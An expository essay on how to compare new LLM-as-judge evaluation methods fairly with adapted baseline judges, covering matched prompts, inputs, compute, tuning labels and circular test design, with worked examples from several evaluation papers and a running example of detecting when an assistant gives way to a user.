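Researchers who build a method for a new property usually want to show that it does better than the judges people already use. Those judges weren't designed for the property, so the researchers adapt one and publish both scores. The comparison can be unfair even if both scores are accurate, because the method may have had better information than the judge, or the researchers may have put more work into the method's prompt.

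Suppose the researcher in the running example builds a detector that prompts a model separately about each of the three conditions for giving way. The detector labels 93% of conversations correctly, and an adapted G-Eval labels 74% correctly. What the 19-point gap means depends on how the researcher adapted G-Eval.

### Common justifications

An adapted judge is often the only baseline available for a new property, but that doesn't make it a strong one. Nor does the fact that G-Eval and Prometheus accept any criterion, since they can return a score that doesn't measure the criterion they were given.

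Using the same model for the method and the baseline removes one important difference, but the prompts still differ. *Beyond Binary Labels* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested the model Hy3 as a safety judge with three prompts, and Hy3's agreement with people ranged from 86.9% to 95.3% depending on the prompt.

Many researchers keep the framework's original template, which stops them from weakening the baseline, even by accident, and lets others reproduce it. But the template was written for a different property. *GrowLoop* (Lin, Gao et al., 2026) compared existing methods with people's ratings of how human-like chat replies are. Rankings from the standard MT-Bench prompt had an average correlation of −0.31 with the human rankings. RM-R1, a model trained on general preferences, agreed with people on only 25% of the pairs where they rated one reply higher, so reversing all its choices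 would have given 75%. *GrowLoop* explains that such models favour detailed replies, while its raters often wanted short ones. These baselines did detect a difference between the replies, but it was not a difference in how human-like they were.

Researchers decide for themselves which edits are necessary, which weakens the last defence, that they made only the necessary ones. Tang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Learning an Efficient Multi-Turn Dialogue Evaluator from Multiple Judges*, removed the reference answer from the Prometheus prompts "to ensure fair comparisons", since their own evaluator doesn't use one. This made the inputs equal but removed one that the Prometheus models were trained to rely on.

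G-Eval scores engagingness or coherence with its original prompt, so its failure to detect surrenders is unsurprising. If the researcher rewrites the prompt, the judge becomes partly the researcher's own work, and a poor result may reflect how the prompt was written. Rewriting is still the better choice, but the researcher then has to show that the new prompt was a serious attempt.

### What should be equal

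The baseline's prompt should include the full definition of the property that the method uses, including the rules for borderline cases. For example, if the detector counts "Canberra is the official answer, but you may well be right" as giving way, but the baseline's prompt doesn't mention hedged replies, the baseline may lose points for not following a rule that was missing from its prompt.

**Inputs.** If the detector receives the whole conversation and the correct answer, the baseline should receive them too. Some frameworks can't take these inputs, and if one of them fails, that shows only that it was the wrong choice of baseline.

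The adapted judge and the judge it is compared with should use the same version of the same model and have the same opportunity to reason. A judge that must answer in one word is at a disadvantage against one that can list evidence first.

A method tuned on human labels should be compared with a baseline tuned on the same labels. *AutoMetrics* learned from labels that its plain-judge baseline didn't have. Cao and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing ways of fitting judges to human preferences at matched budgets of 544 to 4,352 labels, and they tested them all on the same 11,765 pairs.

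Researchers should try about as many prompts for the baseline judge as for their method, because wording alone can change a judge's results by 20 points or more. Lin and colleagues revised their quality rubric ten times, which raised its agreement with people from 65.4% to 86.6% on the responses used for tuning. Some of that gain may not carry over to new responses, but an unrevised baseline prompt would still be at a large disadvantage.

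If the researcher uses labels to choose the detector's cut-off but counts any G-Eval score of 4 or more as "yes", G-Eval may do worse only because its scores tend to be low or high. The researcher should choose both cut-offs using the same tuning data.

**Compute.** Researchers should also compare a method that calls a model five times with a baseline that makes five calls, such as a majority vote over five runs. Individual calls can also differ in how much compute they use. As *RubriX* (2026) points out, a prompted judge processes the whole rubric again for each text, so it uses more compute as the score descriptions grow in number and length. When matching compute isn't practical, researchers can report it alongside accuracy.

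### When one team writes everything

Even if all these conditions hold, a comparison can be circular. Suppose the researcher reads 100 conversations, decides how to treat hedged replies, trains the labellers to follow that decision, builds it into the detector and then writes the baseline's prompt. The detector and the labels agree partly because both follow the researcher's decision. If 15% of the conversations contain hedged replies and another sensible reading reverses the label on all of them, a judge that follows the other reading perfectly will match only 85% of the labels.

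Giving the baseline the same definition removes this disadvantage but doesn't show that the definition is right. Showing that requires labels from people who know the property and haven't seen the method's rubric or output. It also helps if someone else writes the baseline's prompt, using the same definition and tuning labels, before anyone scores the test set.

The choice of test cases can be circular too. Lin and colleagues tested their judge on 178 conversations that hadn't been used to tune its rubric, but these came from a set of 500 that their system had generated with the help of that rubric. The system kept replacing conversations until the rubric's scores ranked four models closely enough to their known order of ability. Three experts then rated the replies independently, so the labels aren't circular. But people probably tended to prefer the stronger models, so this selection may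 have favoured conversations on which the rubric agrees with people. A fairer test would use conversations chosen without the rubric.

### Comparisons that keep the model fixed

Li and colleagues come closest to a fully controlled comparison. Their benchmark, DiagSafe, has a rubric for each harmful request that lists specific harms to look for in the reply, with exceptions for each harm, such as an explicit refusal. They compared these rubrics with a generic prompt, which asks whether a reply is harmful but gives no criteria, and with a prompt that defines the relevant category of harm and gives detailed rules for it. The table shows each method's agreement with human labels on 236 replies.

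| Judge | Generic prompt | Category rules | Rubric for the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.51% | 82.63% | 89.41% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 85.17% | 84.75% | 90.25% |
| Hy3 | 87.29% | 86.86% | 95.34% |

Giving the judge the category rules hardly changed the results (middle column), so the gain over the generic prompt is unlikely to have come from telling the judge what counts as unsafe. A comparison with the generic prompt alone couldn't have shown this. The labels are also fairly independent of the rubrics, because the three annotators worked from the category rules and weren't shown the rubrics. They gave the same label to 97.88% of the replies. The independence isn't complete, because the same team also checked a sample of the rubrics in a separate review.

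For Hy3, the rubric produced 20 more correct verdicts than the category rules. That difference is unlikely to be chance, even if the two versions never made the same mistake (*p* ≈ 0.003). But the generic prompt and the category rules required a one-word answer, while the rubric required the judge to answer each item separately, record its evidence and check the exceptions before giving a verdict. The comparison lacks a control in which the judge gets the category rules and must also record evidence for each rule before its verdict. We can therefore tell that the complete rubric procedure works better than these two prompts, but not how much of the gain comes from writing a rubric for each request.

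Hy3 also wrote the rubrics, and it gained the most from them. But the other two models gained at least 5.5 points over the category rules, so Hy3's familiarity with its own writing can't explain the whole effect.

*Checklist Engineering Empowers Multilingual LLM Judges* (Ghiasvand Mohammadkhani and Beigy, 2025) also compares two ways of using one model, Qwen2.5-7B. In the paper's method, CE-Judge, the model first extracts the main concepts from the instruction and the reply. It then writes two checklists, each based on an English translation of one text and the concepts of the other. Finally, it answers the most useful questions on the checklists and gives its verdict.

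| Test | Plain Qwen2.5-7B | CE-Judge | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, 11 languages (accuracy) | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Chat, 7 languages (accuracy) | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Literary translation (Kendall's tau) | 0.17 | 0.38 | 0.38 |

The gains are large on reasoning and translation but less consistent on chat, where accuracy is unchanged in English and falls from 0.75 to 0.60 in German.

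Ghiasvand Mohammadkhani and Beigy took the scores for the plain judge from an earlier paper instead of running it themselves, so the prompts and settings may differ in ways unrelated to checklists. They also wrote separate prompts for each dataset. The translation prompt tells the judge to criticise overly literal translations and describes what earns a 1, 3, 5 or 7. If the earlier prompt lacked this guidance, the guidance could account for some of the gain.

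CE-Judge also makes five model calls for a single text and up to nine for a pair. Repeated scoring can help a plain judge too, as Lail and Markham found when they averaged eight scores. The published comparison therefore lacks a control in which plain Qwen gets the same task guidance and a similar number of calls. CE-Judge beats an earlier score for the same model, but without that control we can't tell how much of the gain comes from the checklists.

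### Comparisons with many existing judges

Lin and colleagues compared their judge with nine baselines, which makes the result look robust. They used only replies that all three experts had rated the same, which left 355 pairs from 132 conversations. The table shows some of the results. Tie-aware accuracy counts a verdict as correct only if it matches the human result, including ties. Pair accuracy excludes pairs that people rated equal and gives half credit when the method returns a tie.

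| Method | Tie-aware accuracy | Pair accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain judge, no examples | 0.25 | 0.42 |
| Plain judge, three examples | 0.37 | 0.57 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| OpenJudge | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| ICAI | 0.58 | 0.85 |
| GrowLoop | 0.78 | 0.87 |

Most of the baselines weren't built to measure human-likeness and didn't learn from the 200 labelled replies used to tune GrowLoop. ICAI and OpenJudge generated their rubrics from those replies, which makes them the most informative comparisons. GrowLoop leads ICAI by 20 points on tie-aware accuracy but by only 2 on pair accuracy.

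The treatment of ties probably explains much of the larger lead. Skywork-Reward-V2 gives continuous scores, so it should almost never return a tie. If so, the share of pairs that people didn't rate equal is its tie-aware accuracy divided by its pair accuracy, 0.22/0.39, or about 56%. A method that always picked a winner therefore couldn't have a tie-aware accuracy above about 0.56. All eight of ICAI's criteria begin "Select the response that", and none describes a tie. GrowLoop's final scores use the same three levels as the human ratings, with a cut-off of 3.9 between "poor" and "good" that was set during tuning, so two replies can easily get the same score.

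About 200 pairs remain after ties are removed, so a 2-point lead is roughly four pairs. The researchers could have tested whether GrowLoop's rubric is better than ICAI's, or only better at recognising ties, by using the tuning labels to choose a tie rule for ICAI.

One of their case studies has a similar problem. A user at the stove asks when to add peppercorns, and people prefer a one-sentence answer to a longer one. All nine baselines chose the longer answer or returned a tie. Lin and colleagues say this is because none had an explicit criterion against unnecessary detail. But the OpenJudge rubric in their appendix includes an instruction to "prioritize concise, immediately actionable guidance" in urgent situations, so that judge had a relevant criterion and either failed to apply it or gave it too little weight.

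Lin and colleagues don't name the model behind the prompt-based baselines or print their prompts. They publish only 5 of their own rubric's 18 quality dimensions and 3 of its 6 safety standards, so outsiders can't give the full rubric to a plain judge. The results support the claim that the complete GrowLoop judge beats these nine methods on these conversations. They also suggest that general judges can recognise human-like replies, because GrowLoop's judge is a general model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with a detailed rubric.

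Tang and colleagues test a different kind of evaluator, MTDEval, which gives each conversation a numerical score instead of writing a verdict. The score comes from a small network added to ArmoRM, an existing 8-billion-parameter model. They trained this network on about 11,000 pairs of conversations labelled by five LLM judges. The first three rows of the table give Pearson correlations with human scores, and the last two give accuracy on pairs without ties.

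| Test | Prometheus 2 (7B) | ArmoRM | MTDEval | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xDial-IEval | 0.591 | 0.519 | 0.612 | 0.615 |
| MT-Bench | 0.548 | 0.455 | 0.587 | 0.708 |
| Daily-MTD | 0.594 | 0.589 | 0.662 | 0.691 |
| MT-Bench, pairs | 73.48% | 80.53% | 91.93% | 90.58% |
| Chatbot Arena, pairs | 59.94% | 68.95% | 81.29% | 79.53% |

The comparison with ArmoRM is the cleanest because MTDEval starts from the same model, and it shows that the added training helped on all five tests. The comparison with Prometheus 2 is harder to interpret because that model had no reference answers and no training on the new labels. It is also unclear which prompt Prometheus 2 received. According to one appendix, every model kept its original template, but the next appendix presents default prompts for all LLM judges. The obvious control, Prometheus 2 with its usual layout and reference answers, is missing.

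GPT-4o and the three other large general models in the comparison were also among the five judges that labelled MTDEval's training data. When MTDEval does about as well as they do, this is good evidence that a small model can learn to imitate their verdicts. MTDEval also takes 0.10 seconds to rate a conversation, compared with 1.36 for Prometheus 2. For someone scoring millions of conversations, that speed may matter more than whether the accuracy comparison was perfectly fair.

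### What happened when researchers tuned older baselines

Weak baselines have misled researchers in other parts of machine learning. *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* (2017) retuned several kinds of language model and found that a standard older design then outperformed newer ones. *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (2020) re-examined methods that learn how similar two images are, and found that most of the large improvement reported over several years disappeared when the methods were compared under equal conditions.

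Neither study involved LLM judges, so the results may not apply to them. But when Kleinkop and colleagues tuned a G-Eval prompt, its average error fell by more than half, at least until the distribution of human scores changed. A new method with half the original prompt's error would have looked impressive, but it would have been no better than the tuned G-Eval.

### Giving a plain judge the same information

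The most informative control is a plain judge that gets everything the new method gets except its special procedure. In the running example, this judge uses the same model as the detector and receives the full definition, the whole conversation, the correct answer and the same labelled examples. It may reason before answering, but it gives its verdict in one call instead of answering three questions separately.

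The control splits the detector's lead in two:

$$A_{\text{method}} - A_{\text{baseline}} = (A_{\text{method}} - A_{\text{plain}}) + (A_{\text{plain}} - A_{\text{baseline}})$$

Here *A* is accuracy on the same test set. The first difference on the right is the gain from the method's procedure, and the second is the gain from better information and tuning. The researcher can go further by adding the information one step at a time, as in this invented test on 200 conversations:

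| Judge | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| G-Eval with a one-sentence criterion | 148 | 74% |
| Plain judge with the full definition | 164 | 82% |
| The same, with the whole conversation and correct answer | 176 | 88% |
| The same, with labelled examples | 182 | 91% |
| Detector with three separate questions | 186 | 93% |

Information that any judge could have used accounts for 17 points of the 19-point lead, and the detector's procedure accounts for only 2. The gain from each step depends on the order of the steps, because a detailed definition helps little when the judge can't see the conversation the definition refers to.

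The last 2 points may also be luck. Suppose the detector is right and the plain judge wrong on 10 conversations, and the reverse is true on 6. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 45% of the time. The researcher would need a larger test set to show that the three questions help.

A long definition can put the plain judge at a disadvantage if the judge has to assess all its criteria in one call. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that a judge's verdict on one criterion can change for the same response depending on which other criteria it assesses at the same time. A single call is the right control when the detector's main idea is to ask separate questions. If the main idea is something else, such as a new way of combining verdicts, the plain judge should have separate calls too.

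The control needs to be different when the new method is mostly a rubric. A plain judge with the full GrowLoop rubric would be nearly the same as GrowLoop, so a similar score would only show that the scoring formula adds little. To test the way the rubric was produced, the researchers would need to compare it with another rubric written from the same 200 labelled replies with comparable effort, perhaps by an expert in an afternoon.

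Beating even a strong plain judge doesn't prove that general judges can't measure the property. The experiment compares the method with $M_{J,r}$ for one model *J* and one rubric *r*. The claim that general judges can't measure the property covers every model and every rubric, so a single successful combination would refute it. Failed attempts are evidence for the claim, especially if several people have tried hard with several strong models. A proof is possible when the judge's inputs lack the necessary information, such as when it sees only the assistant's last message, but the proof applies only to judges with those inputs.

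### What an imperfect baseline can still show

Few comparisons can meet every condition. A model like Skywork-Reward-V2 has no place in its input for a definition, and a team studying a new property may not have the labels or money to tune several baselines. Requiring perfectly equal comparisons would keep many useful first studies from being published.

An unmodified judge is also the right baseline when the claim is about its original prompt. For example, a company that already uses the standard MT-Bench prompt to choose between chatbots needs to know that this prompt tends to prefer the replies people find less human-like. Rewriting the prompt for the test would hide that preference.

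Even a hastily adapted judge can support a strong conclusion if it scores well. If an adapted G-Eval labels 91% of conversations correctly and the detector labels 93%, there is little reason to build the detector, since a better prompt would probably narrow the gap. Apart from sampling error and luck in choosing the prompt, the adapted judge's score is a lower limit on the accuracy general judges can reach.

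A purpose-built method may be worth using even when a plain judge is just as accurate. The detector's three answers show which condition decided each verdict, so a person can check that condition instead of rereading the whole conversation.

When the baseline is rough, the researcher should publish its exact prompt, inputs, model version and cut-off, along with the number of prompts tried, so that another team can improve the prompt and run it on the same conversations. The claim should also name what was compared, as in "The detector labelled 93% of conversations correctly, compared with 74% for G-Eval with a one-sentence criterion." If someone later wrote a prompt that reached 91%, that claim would still be accurate, but the broader claim that "LLM judges cannot detect surrenders" would be false.
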